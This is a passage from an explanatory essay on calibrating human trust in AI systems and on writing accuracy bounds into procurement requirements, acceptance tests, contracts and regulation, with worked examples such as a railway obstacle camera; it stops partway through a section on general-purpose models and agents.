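*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

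According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse commonly results from false alarms, often because designers ignore how rarely the danger occurs. A hypothetical railway camera detects 99% of obstacles and gives a false alarm on 1% of clear stretches of track. If one stretch in 1,000 has an obstacle, only about 9% of the alarms are real. A driver who hears about ten false alarms for every real one may start to ignore them all, even though the camera meets a bound on missed obstacles. A supplier who wants to prevent disuse therefore has to limit false alarms too.

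### Trust that changes with the conditions

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the system on. They describe how well trust fits a system's capabilities in three ways:

- *Calibration* is the match between the level of trust and the system's capability. Over-trust exceeds the capability, and distrust falls short of it.
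- *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. A user who trusts a 60% accurate system almost as much as a 95% accurate one has poor resolution.
- *Specificity* is how closely trust follows a particular function of the system (functional specificity) or its capability at a particular moment (temporal specificity).

Temporal specificity matters most when a bound holds only under certain conditions. In an invented example, a fifth of the images are foggy. A vehicle recogniser is right on 95% of the clear images and 55% of the foggy ones, while an analyst working alone is right on 75% of each.

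| How the analyst uses the recogniser | Right in clear air | Right in fog | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always follows it | 95% | 55% | 87% |
| Follows it half of the time, at random | 85% | 65% | 81% |
| Follows it only in clear air | 95% | 75% | 91% |

An analyst who expects the recogniser to be right 87% of the time is calibrated on average but over-trusts it in fog. A warning that makes this analyst more cautious everywhere lowers overall accuracy from 87% to 81%. A warning helps only if it makes the analyst rely on the recogniser less in fog but not in clear air. So an experiment that measures only whether a stated figure raises or lowers trust can't show whether a bound is useful.

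### What people do with an accuracy figure

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran three experiments with workers recruited online in the US. In the first, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in 40 speed dates would want to see their dates again. For each date, they made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some people were told nothing about the model's accuracy, and others were told that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of an earlier test set. Everyone saw the same model predictions. After 20 dates, a screen showed them their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone.

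The main measure was how often people who had disagreed with the model switched to its answer. Before the feedback, the stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching. People who had heard 90% or 95% switched more often than the rest. Those who had heard 60% or 70% behaved much like those who had heard nothing, even though a model that is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question is only slightly better than chance. After the feedback, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

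The second experiment, with 757 people, used observed accuracies of 55% and 100%. Among people who saw the model get 55% right, Yin and colleagues found no significant difference between those who were told it was 60% accurate and those who were told 90%. In the third, with 1,042 people, observed accuracy affected how often people followed the model whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%, but stated accuracy still had an effect.

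Participants may have been right to give their own experience so much weight. A model that gets 16 out of 20 answers right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to 94% (exact two-sided 95% interval). The stated figures came from a test on 500 speed daters, which is much better evidence if the new cases resemble the old ones, but if the conditions have changed, the 20 new cases may be the only relevant evidence. Participants had no description of the conditions, so they couldn't tell whether the conditions had changed. The experiments are strong evidence that people respond to an accuracy figure, but they didn't test whether people respond to the conditions attached to it.

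A confidence score can change from one prediction to the next. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, added such scores to the speed-dating task and varied the model's confidence, stated accuracy and observed accuracy. Higher confidence made people believe more strongly that the predictions were right, but it had no reliable effect on how often they followed them. Stated and observed accuracy both affected how often people followed the model.

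Rechkemmer and Yin also cite research that found the opposite, that people trusted a model more when its confidence was high. Other research they cite found that people's ability to use such scores varied with their skill in maths and logic. They limit their own findings to laypeople making low-stakes decisions. A trained analyst may well use a confidence score better, but the Air Force program's 90% would have misled even someone who used it well.

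Setting expectations before use has had similarly limited effects. Researchers built an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests with exactly 50% accuracy. Among 116 people, those who saw a gauge showing this figure still expected about 68% accuracy, compared with 79% for those who didn't see it. In a second experiment, 325 people handled 20 emails each. Those shown an accuracy gauge, example results or a control for the assistant's sensitivity did the task no better or faster than those shown none of these.

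The second experiment also compared two versions of the assistant, both 50% accurate. One mostly made false highlights and the other mostly missed requests. After using them, people estimated the first version's accuracy at about 71% and the second's at about 58%. Users can ignore a false highlight, but after a missed request they have to read more and schedule the meeting by hand. People's experience is therefore a biased measure of the failure rate, because they give more weight to errors that make more work for them. If a supplier states the rates of misses and false alarms separately, users at least have the right figures to compare with their experience.

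### Telling people where a system fails

In *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018) gave people more than a single figure by describing the limitations of a self-driving car. Forty-eight people completed rides in the passenger seat of a driving simulator, with an emergency stop button. A full ride lasted about ten minutes and included five hazards, such as a pedestrian who suddenly changed direction and traffic lights in fog or rain. The study used a weak system, which could handle one of the five hazards, and a strong system, which could handle four.

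Thirty-three people rode with the same system twice. Before the second ride, a researcher read them a script about its capabilities and limitations. The script gave reasons as well as rules, explaining, for example, that a cheap camera recognises images less well in rain, snow or fog, and has trouble detecting light-coloured objects against a bright sky. The reasons were meant to help passengers think of other situations in which the car might fail. This could help with conditions that nobody has listed, such as the low sun that the railway camera's envelope left out.

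| System | Hazards it could handle | Trust before and after the script | Needless stops before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 of 5 | 32.4%, 65.4% | 0.47, 2.67 |
| Strong | 4 of 5 | 54.2%, 70.5% | 1.73, 1.36 |

Passengers trusted the weak car twice as much after hearing what was wrong with it, and almost as much as the strong one. Khastgir and colleagues suggest that the ratings converged because trust had become better calibrated, although the result also looks like over-trust with poor resolution. The wording of the question offers some support for their view, because it defined trust in the system as trust that it does what its maker advertises. A weak car that fails exactly as described deserves a high rating on that definition. The rating is therefore better evidence about the description than about whether people would rely on the car in fog.

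The needless stops are better evidence, since they record what people did. Khastgir and colleagues count a stop as needless if the car could have handled the situation, and take it as a sign of distrust. By this measure, the script made people underuse the weak car. But the scoring rewarded caution. Participants lost 200 points for a needless stop, gained 200 for a justified one, and lost 10,000 for a crash. If we ignore the few points lost while the car stood still, stopping gave a better expected score whenever the chance of a crash was above about 2%. People who had just heard about the weak car's many limitations therefore had good reason to stop it often.

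The same level of reliance can therefore be too low or sensible, depending on how much harm each kind of error does. In real traffic, a needless emergency stop can cause a collision, so the best threshold for stopping would be higher than in the simulator.

The design also leaves some doubt about what caused the changes. The script always came before the second ride, so people had already ridden with the same system once. The 15 people in the control group rode with a different system the second time, so their results don't show how trust changes when people ride with the same system twice without an explanation.

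*Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites this experiment and earlier ones as evidence that people who know a system's limitations in advance lose less trust when it makes mistakes. That should reduce disuse, because a user who expects one failure in every hundred cases won't give up on the system at the first one. But users also need to notice when a system does worse than promised. If the true failure rate were 1%, five or more failures would occur in only about 1 in 300 runs of 100 independent cases. A user who sees that many should report them rather than dismiss them as known limitations.

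### Reliance on AI advice and confident wording

Recent experiments usually measure appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In the preregistered experiment from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. When people saw only its overall recommendation, they relied on it appropriately in 61.8% of trials. This rose to 63.1% with separate advice for each type of input, 63.9% with explanations, and 66.9% with both.

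These gains don't necessarily mean that people became better at spotting the AI's mistakes. The AI was usually right, so anything that made people follow it more would also tend to raise their scores. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%, more than any of the four groups averaged. To find out whether more detailed advice improves people's judgement, a tester has to compare how often they follow the AI when it is right with how often they follow it when it is wrong.

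The wording of a language model's answer can also act as an informal claim about its accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how often people relied on answers that contained expressions of certainty, and found an average of 65.42% across languages. The study then multiplied the reliance rates by each model's rate of overconfident answers to estimate how often people would rely on a wrong answer that was worded confidently. The estimate was nearly 10% for GPT-4o, the most accurate model tested, and 40% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

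Both models date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The multiplication also assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones when both are worded confidently, but someone who knows the subject would probably reject some of the wrong ones. Still, a supplier who publishes a cautious bound but sells a model that words every answer with certainty gives users conflicting signals, and they see the confident one far more often.

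Under-reliance also occurs with language models. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites earlier work in which some users hesitated to accept a model's predictions even when the model was substantially more accurate than people. Explanations didn't remove this reluctance. Stating a lower accuracy or adding more warnings would presumably have increased it.

### Manuals, model cards and scorecards

Suppliers usually state a system's limits in a document, such as a model card, which briefly describes a model's data, intended use and performance. Blasch and colleagues compare the card to a "soup label" and want a certified system to come with one in addition to its manual. After an accident, investigators can use the card to check whether the user kept to the intended conditions. They can do this even if the user never read it, so the card may protect the supplier without making the user any safer.

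For systems that combine several data sources, Blasch and colleagues recommend the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), a checklist with nine standards. An assessor rates how well a system meets each one:

| Standard | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | A description of the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods |
| Uncertainty | An explanation of the uncertainties in the main judgements |
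| Distinguishing | A separation of information from assumptions, or of collected images from rendered ones |
| Analysis of alternatives | Other plausible answers, such as a second type of target |
| Customer relevance | A clear connection to the customer's needs |
| Logical argumentation | Clear rules or statistical reasoning |
| Consistency | The same results with similar data |
| Accuracy | Accurate judgements, with results for each scenario in the case of image classifiers |
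| Visualisation | Useful displays, such as heat maps |

The standards on sourcing, uncertainty and accuracy could prompt an assessor to look for the parts of a bound, particularly in the version for image classifiers, which mentions detection rates, false-alarm rates and operating conditions. But none of them requires a confidence level, a number of test cases or a list of untested conditions. Workado's 98.3% figure might have scored well on accuracy. A strict assessor would have caught the problem under sourcing, because the test data were academic abstracts, but a lenient one might have accepted a tidy description of the data.

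Blasch and colleagues say that MAST gives a "rough qualitative estimate" of a system's maturity, but they offer no evidence about its effect on users. They hope it will build trust, which is the wrong goal for a weak system. For model documentation in general, *Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that no conclusive study had yet shown whether information about a model's performance is useful, or to whom. Later experiments with confidence scores and AI advice mostly report averages over laypeople, so it remains largely unclear which users benefit from such information.

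Users may also overlook the conditions attached to a stated limit. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy and others in which people chose between pairs of fictitious models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. People paid most attention to the amount of training data, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy. They less often considered whether the training data were relevant to the task. A buyer makes the same mistake by relying on a detector tested on abstracts to check advertisements.

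Users may also spend very little time on a document. In the second email experiment, people looked at the material about the assistant for an average of 15 seconds. In the first, the researchers excluded the 23% of participants who failed a check that asked what they had seen on the previous page. Participants were paid and had only one short page to read, so people probably read a long manual even less carefully.

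A supplier could put the conditions first and describe them in terms that a user can recognise during work. For the vehicle recogniser, the top of the card might read "Clear air: wrong on at most 1 image in 15. Fog: wrong on up to half of images, so check each one yourself" (invented limits). The confidence level and test plan can follow on the next page for the buyer's engineers. It is easy to test whether such a card would change what analysts do in fog, and the supplier should do so before relying on it.

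### Driver assistance on the road

Both misuse and disuse occur with driver-assistance systems. Khastgir and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found some features in use for only 51% of motorway driving time, which they consider low. The Dutch Safety Board in 2019 and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 2022 reported crashes related to drivers' over-trust.

The best-known case is Tesla's Autopilot, which steers, brakes and accelerates but, as Tesla's manuals stated, needs an attentive driver. In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation and concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. It blamed the combination of weak measures to keep drivers engaged and controls that placed few limits on Autopilot's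 use. Tesla had already added more warnings through a software recall in December 2023, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether that update was sufficient.

A count of fatal crashes doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the distance driven, and it doesn't show how the same drivers would have done without Autopilot. The investigation is still good evidence that a manual, even a correct one, doesn't prevent misuse when drivers' experience seems to contradict it. A driver who has covered thousands of uneventful miles has seen very high accuracy, and the experiments by Yin and colleagues suggest that this will make a written warning much less effective.

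The product's name may have added to the problem. Khastgir and colleagues argue that people form beliefs about a system from marketing, news and conversation before they first use it, and that inaccurate marketing can cause over-trust. California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case against Tesla over its advertising. In December 2025, the department adopted a judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and threatened to suspend the company's licences. In February 2026, it announced that Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing and would avoid a suspension. Changing the name may correct new customers' expectations, but it does little for owners who have already formed habits.

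### Warning users or locking the system

A supplier who doubts that users will respect the limits can enforce them by disabling the system outside its operating envelope. In the analyst example, locking the recogniser in fog produces the best result in the table, 91%, and the analyst does not have to remember anything or notice the fog.

The difference between a warning and a lock also affects the bound. The stop-sign calculation gave the supplier credit for a position check that detects half of all out-of-envelope use 99% of the time, which left a share of 0.00025 undetected. If the check only displays a warning and drivers heed 60% of warnings (an invented figure), the share that counts against the bound rises to 0.00035. A supplier who relies on warnings must therefore measure how often users obey them, and measure it again as users get used to the system. With a lock, the supplier only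 has to show that the check and the fallback work.

Locks also have drawbacks, starting with false alarms. If the fog sensor also disables the recogniser on a tenth of clear images, the analyst's overall result drops from 91% to 89.4%. That is still better than always following the recogniser, but a less accurate monitor could easily cancel the gain. The three runway monitors together rejected 41% of all images, and the model had been right on about three quarters of those. Users would look for a way around a lock that blocks so many correct answers, or give up on the system.

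The fallback may also be worse than the system, even where the system has no bound. If the analyst alone were right on only 50% of foggy images, overall accuracy would be 86% with the lock and 87% if the analyst always followed the recogniser. A warning lets the user decide whether to rely on the system, and the user may know something that the supplier doesn't, such as that a second image of the same vehicle is on its way.

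In driving, the most serious difficulty with a lock is its timing. Blasch and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could turn its AI off and return control to the driver when fog makes the images too noisy. But Khastgir and colleagues note that automation turns drivers into passive monitors, a role people are badly suited to. The car would hand over control when visibility is worst, to a driver who may not have been watching the road. If the driver needed eight seconds to take over (an invented figure), a car at 100 km/h would cover about 220 m in that time. Refusing to start the system when fog is forecast, or slowing down and stopping, is safer than switching off suddenly. Refusing to start also works well for boundaries that a car can anticipate, such as the end of a motorway.

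A lock can also create a new kind of over-trust. Users who find that the system switches itself off in fog may conclude that it works whenever it is on. If the system can detect fog but not a low sun, these users will be less alert to the sun than if there had been no lock. The supplier therefore has to state which limits the system enforces and which the user has to watch for.

A lock is most justified where a sensor can measure the boundary reliably, failures outside it are dangerous, and the user has a safe alternative. Where the boundary depends on something only a person can judge, the supplier has to rely on the user, but can still require a deliberate confirmation before the system continues and keep a record of each one. Those records also help to estimate how much use occurs outside the envelope.

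Users who have to notice for themselves when a system is outside its stated limits need practice as well as a document. Blasch and colleagues point out that we certify drivers as well as cars, and suggest something similar for people who work with AI. A test for analysts could mix clear and foggy images, include some of the recogniser's real mistakes, and measure how often each analyst accepts its answers in each condition. An analyst who accepts them equally often in both hasn't learned to apply the limit, even if they know what it is.

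## Putting bounds into requirements, acceptance tests and contracts

Users can stay within a system's limits only if someone has obtained those limits from the supplier. The acquirer, the organisation that specifies, buys and accepts the system, has the best chance of obtaining them before it signs the contract. A supplier that has promised only "high accuracy" has little reason to pay later for a test that might embarrass it.

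Suppose a railway operator wants to buy the obstacle-detecting camera for its regional trains. All the figures in this purchase are invented.

### From a need to a requirement

The operator needs drivers to learn about people and vehicles on the track in time to stop. The requirement should describe that outcome and leave the technology to the bidders. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) likewise treats the use of AI as a design choice, which shouldn't itself be a requirement. A bidder whose laser scanner involves no machine learning then has to pass the same test as everyone else. The operator might write:

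> Under the conditions in Annex A, the system fails to warn the driver in time in at most 2% of encounters with an obstacle. The operator tests this at 95% confidence on encounters sampled in the proportions given in Annex B.

Annex A is the operating envelope, and Annex B is the operational profile. The clause counts encounters rather than video frames because frames from the same encounter aren't independent. It counts late warnings as failures because a camera can label most frames correctly and still warn too late. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly warns that a module's technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operation.

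The operator also needs the resources to run the test. According to the guidebook, testers should check this before a requirement becomes final, since a requirement can be testable in principle but need far too many cases. A limit of 2% takes at least 149 staged encounters, whereas a limit of 0.01% would take almost 30,000.

Rare but critical situations need their own clause. According to the guidebook, representative data can be counterproductive when a system must work well on very rare events. For example, the operator should set a separate limit for children and stage enough encounters with dummies to test it.

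### An acceptance plan

Factories have long decided whether to accept a batch of goods by testing a sample and counting the defects, a method called acceptance sampling. The operator can test the camera the same way, by fixing the number of encounters and the maximum number of failures, and accepting the camera if it doesn't exceed that maximum. Under each plan in the table, a camera that fails 2% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing.

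| Failures allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true failure rate is 2% | If it is 1% | If it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 5% | 22% | 47% |
| 1 | 236 | 5% | 32% | 67% |
| 2 | 313 | 5% | 39% | 79% |
| 4 | 456 | 5% | 52% | 92% |

The 5% is the acquirer's risk, the chance of accepting a camera that is just bad enough that it should be rejected. The supplier's risk is the chance that a good camera fails the test. For a camera that misses 0.5% of obstacles, a quarter of the contract limit, the supplier's risk is 53% under the zero-failure plan and 8% under the plan that allows four failures.

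The zero-failure plan is the cheapest to run, but a camera has a 92% chance of passing it only if it fails no more than about once in 1,800 encounters. A hurried acquirer may choose the plan for its low cost and think it strict but fair. A sensible bidder will raise its price to cover the risk of failing the test, or will not bid.

If a staged encounter costs €200, the larger plan costs €61,400 more and lowers the chance of rejecting the good camera by about 45 percentage points. It pays for itself if a wrongful rejection would cost the two parties more than about €138,000 in delay and repeated work.

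The operator can save money by stopping at the fifth failure, because the result can no longer change. A camera that fails 10% of the time will reach that point after about 50 encounters on average. Adding encounters after a disappointing result or allowing unlimited retries would raise the acquirer's risk. If a camera fails 2% of the time and the supplier can submit it three times, with new encounters each time, the chance that it passes at least once is about 14%. The contract should allow a retry only after the supplier has found and corrected a cause, and should limit the number of retries.

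A second clause will limit false alarms. If the camera has to pass both tests, the operator needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a camera that is too bad in either respect has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for it. The supplier faces a higher risk of having a good camera rejected, since a camera with a 92% chance of passing each test passes both only about 84% of the time if the results are independent.

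Under the guidebook, programmes are also expected to accept a shortfall on one requirement in return for better results on another, as long as the mission still succeeds. An operator might well prefer a camera with slightly too many false alarms but very few misses. The parties should agree on such trade-offs before the test, because otherwise a supplier can try to negotiate after every failure.

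### Who holds the test data

The plan works only if the supplier hasn't seen the encounters. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, distinguishes two test sets. Developers and testers share the first so that they measure the model in the same way. Testers withhold the second, the independent test set, which has no cases in common with the developer's data. A trusted agent helps build and maintain this independent set.

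Under the manual, the independent set should both represent operations and contain new kinds of example that show how robust the model is. These aims conflict if the tester reports a single figure. If half of the encounters are typical and half are deliberately unusual, the overall failure rate does not describe normal service or any other real situation. The tester should score the two halves separately and base the bound on the typical half.

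The manual also has testers and programme managers use the contract to seek access to training data, trained models and settings. Suppliers may regard all of these as trade secrets. The guidebook suggests asking for bids at several levels of disclosure, while testers estimate how much time and money each level would save. Comparing the bid prices with these savings is a better way to decide how much disclosure to require than arguing about secrecy in principle.

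An acquirer with its own hidden test cases needs only the finished camera to calculate a bound. Access to the training data helps the acquirer find leaked test cases and choose difficult conditions, and this access matters more when the acquirer has to use the supplier's recordings. The guidebook warns that a simulated scene that looks convincing to an engineer may be a misleading test of a model, because models and physical systems respond to different features of their input.

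Suppliers can fairly object that the tester in a hidden test may have labelled a case wrongly or gone outside the envelope. The operator can publish the sampling plan and labelling rules in advance, and let the supplier inspect failures after the verdict. The review then has to cover successes too. Suppose a fifth of the recorded failures are labelling mistakes and an equal number of real failures were recorded as successes. The true failure rate is still 2%, but if the supplier gets only the false failures corrected, the camera's chance of passing the 456-encounter test rises from 5% to about 15%.

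Acquirers without test staff may eventually get help from NIST. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), its new programme accepts tasks with datasets that others cannot access, and tests volunteers' models on them. A data provider learns how leading models perform on its own task without running the evaluation. NIST publishes each model's scores with measures of uncertainty, which many benchmark tables lack.

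The programme started in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the tests, which are image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. In the first of four phases, NIST will accept only a very limited number of further tests and models, so few acquirers can use the programme yet. NIST also cautions in its *FAQs* against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. Sequestering the test data prevents leaks, but it doesn't make a score on genomics images a bound on performance for a railway.

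Some acquirers are building their own tests instead. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that the Pentagon and the US intelligence director's office have asked industry for benchmarks that the government defines, that resist gaming and that work with any vendor's model. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method, drafted by NIST, that other organisations can use to design evaluations around their own aims. NIST (2026) invited comments from procurement specialists as well as researchers.

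### What official rules require

The table compares the Pentagon's manual with the EU's AI Act, the approach of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to medical devices, and the plans of EASA, the European aviation regulator.

| Rules | Envelope | Interval or confidence level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Yes. Testers define the operational space and give reasons for expecting performance across it | Statistical analysis, but no set confidence level | In force since December 2024 |
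| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | In part. Intended purpose, and known circumstances that may affect accuracy | No | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FDA | In part. Intended use, including patients and setting | Confidence intervals, in draft guidance of 2025 | FDA reviews devices now |
| EASA | Yes. A declared operational domain | Quantified bounds, in a 2024 concept paper | Proposal |

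The manual comes closest to requiring a complete bound. Test plans must address conditions that could push a system outside its "expected parameters and quantified bounds", and testers must examine whether users can predict how the system will behave outside its performance envelope. The manual doesn't specify how large a test must be or how certain its result must be, so a programme could comply by running a small test and reporting no uncertainty interval. It concentrates on supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature.

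The guidebook draws on separate test frameworks from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which divide the work into testing the model, its integration into a larger system, its use by people and its performance in operation. This division helps an acquirer plan, because a limit on the model's errors does not by itself limit the late warnings a driver gets. The division does not determine what the limit should be.

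The AI Act applies mainly to suppliers. Under the European Commission's *Article 15* page, they must declare a high-risk system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. The level must be "appropriate", which the Commission's *Recital 74* ties to the intended purpose and the state of the art. Workado's 98.3% figure would have met the bare duty to declare a level and a metric. Article 13 would have made the figure harder to misuse, because the instructions must also state the intended purpose and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy. Neither article requires a supplier to give the number of test cases or an interval.

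More detail may follow, because Article 15(2) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15*, requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. If those methods include intervals, suppliers will probably adopt them.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them days beforehand. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. An employer that buys a recruitment tool in 2026 and wants its accuracy declared therefore has to require this in the contract.

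The FDA reviews a device for a stated intended use, which specifies who uses it, on which patients and for what. Clearance for a model that helps radiologists find strokes in adults, for example, does not cover children. An intended use is usually broader than an operating envelope, because it may not specify which scanners or image settings the bound covers. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals and for subgroups of patients.

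EASA has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In a paper for a meeting of aviation authorities, EASA says the main requirement is evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. Its 2024 concept paper also asked developers for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which come from learning theory and are often too loose for large networks. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, EASA plans a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework in the rules for each area of aviation.

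Public bodies that buy AI outside these fields can use IEEE's procurement standard 3119, published in May 2025. *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement* (IEEE, 2025) argues that traditional government purchasing no longer suits AI systems. The standard guides a buyer from defining the problem through the call for bids, vendor evaluation and negotiation to monitoring the contract. A general process can remind a buyer to ask whether a product is fit for purpose, but the buyer still has to specify the failure rate and conditions that would make it fit.

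### Retesting after each update

A passed test describes one version of the camera under one set of conditions. The Department of Defense manual requires programme managers to set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding, and a plan for spotting changes in the design or the environment. The railway operator could write four triggers into the contract:

- The supplier changes the software or retrains the model.
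- The supplier or the operator replaces the lens, the sensor or its mounting.
- The share of foggy encounters exceeds the highest value allowed for in Annex B.
- Drivers report five or more missed obstacles in 300 encounters.

The fourth trigger rarely causes a false alarm. A camera that fails 0.5% of the time sets it off in about 2% of such periods, and one that fails 4% of the time sets it off in more than 99%. At a failure rate of exactly 2%, the trigger goes off in only about 72% of periods. It also depends on drivers reporting what they saw, so the operator should check their reports against a sample of recordings.

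The first trigger is the most expensive. If the supplier updates the software every month and each version must pass the 456-encounter test, the operator needs 5,472 staged encounters a year, at a cost of about €1.1 million. The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that such regression testing, which checks that an update hasn't damaged anything, "could be substantial". Suppliers can reasonably object that this rule discourages them from fixing known faults.

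Repeated tests also give bad versions more chances to pass. If all twelve versions in a year failed 2% of the time, the chance of at least one passing would be about 46%.

Both problems shrink if the operator records the sensor data from its staged encounters, keeps the recordings secret and replays them through each new version. The supplier learns only whether each month's version passed. The twelve versions it submits in a year therefore come from at most 4,095 possibilities, because the first version is fixed and each result can at most double the possibilities for the next. Applying the Bonferroni correction to all 4,095 protects the operator even if the supplier uses every result to adjust the next version. This requires about 1,800 recordings, with 13 failures allowed. A camera that fails 0.5% of the time then has roughly a 93% chance of passing each month, and the chance that any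 version failing 2% of the time passes at some point in the year is at most 5%.

A drawback of the method is that the supplier doesn't find out which encounters went wrong, so it needs other cases to learn from. The method also stops working if someone leaks the recordings, or if the sensor changes, because the old recordings no longer show what the new camera would capture.

For small updates, the operator may not need new labels. Suppose it also uses a program that classifies photographs of rails as damaged or sound, and earlier tests support an upper limit of 1.5% on the program's failure rate at 97.5% confidence. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree. If they disagree on 20 of 10,000 randomly chosen photographs, the disagreement rate is at most about 0.31% at 97.5% confidence. Adding the two limits shows that the new version's failure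 rate is at most about 1.8% at 95% confidence. A major update would change too many answers for this bound to be useful, even if most of the changes were improvements.

The FDA allows a maker to submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, describing the intended modifications, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. The parties to a private contract can similarly agree in advance which updates need a replay, which need new encounters and which need a new purchase decision. The choice of test matters, because a plan that permits retraining whenever accuracy "does not fall" on 50 cases would allow many worse versions.

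### Speed against evidence

In 2023 the National Academies found that the US Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems, and recommended that it put a senior official in charge of the problem. The Department of Defense issued a manual on testing such systems in December 2024 and a guidebook two months later. Its office for developmental testing, DTE&A, has no formally approved AI policy yet and refers testers to the guidebook.

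In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which had written the manual. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cut on the grounds that some of the office's functions were redundant and others were not required by law. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reported a reduction from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer, because the military services run the tests themselves.

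A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), remaining staff say they have to assess more programmes, some of them outside their expertise. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The list included only 15 of about 110 projects on a fast-track route to the field.

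These figures cover all weapons, and some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops. But DOT&E has to approve departures from the manual only for systems on the oversight list, so cutting the list leaves more AI systems without that check.

The Pentagon's responsible AI division is also short of staff. It had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to a later GAO audit reported in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a January 2026 strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, and called for adopting the newest AI models within 30 days of release.

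Hegseth has openly defended the change of direction: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." There is a sound argument for this. If soldiers or train drivers now work with something worse, each month of testing also leads to harm, and a rule based only on the harm from bad systems will delay good ones. The commentary in War on the Rocks argues in reply that operators learn to distrust a model whose failures haven't been documented and then work around it, so skipping the tests doesn't even speed up adoption. The experiments on trust give this some support, since people adjust to the errors they see.

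After 59 encounters without a failure, the railway operator can claim with 95% confidence that the camera's failure rate is at most 5%. If drivers alone overlook 10% of obstacles, the operator could reasonably install the camera at that point as an additional aid, in daylight and at low speed, while the tests continue. The contract would state the 5% limit, the operating restrictions and the date by which the supplier must reach a 2% limit. The operator would withhold part of the payment until then.

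## Bounds for general-purpose models and agents

The railway operator can write its two annexes because the camera has one job. Customers use the same language model to write advertisements, summarise contracts or edit software for hours as an agent. Its maker therefore can't define an operating envelope (the conditions in which it has to work) or an operational profile (how often each condition will occur). Test results also depend on the prompt, the tools and the scoring rules, which vary between customers.

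### One model, many success rates

OpenAI measures how often AI agents complete research tasks for its own staff. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives a success rate of 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring model training, 72% for answering technical questions, 29% for building training and evaluation environments, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

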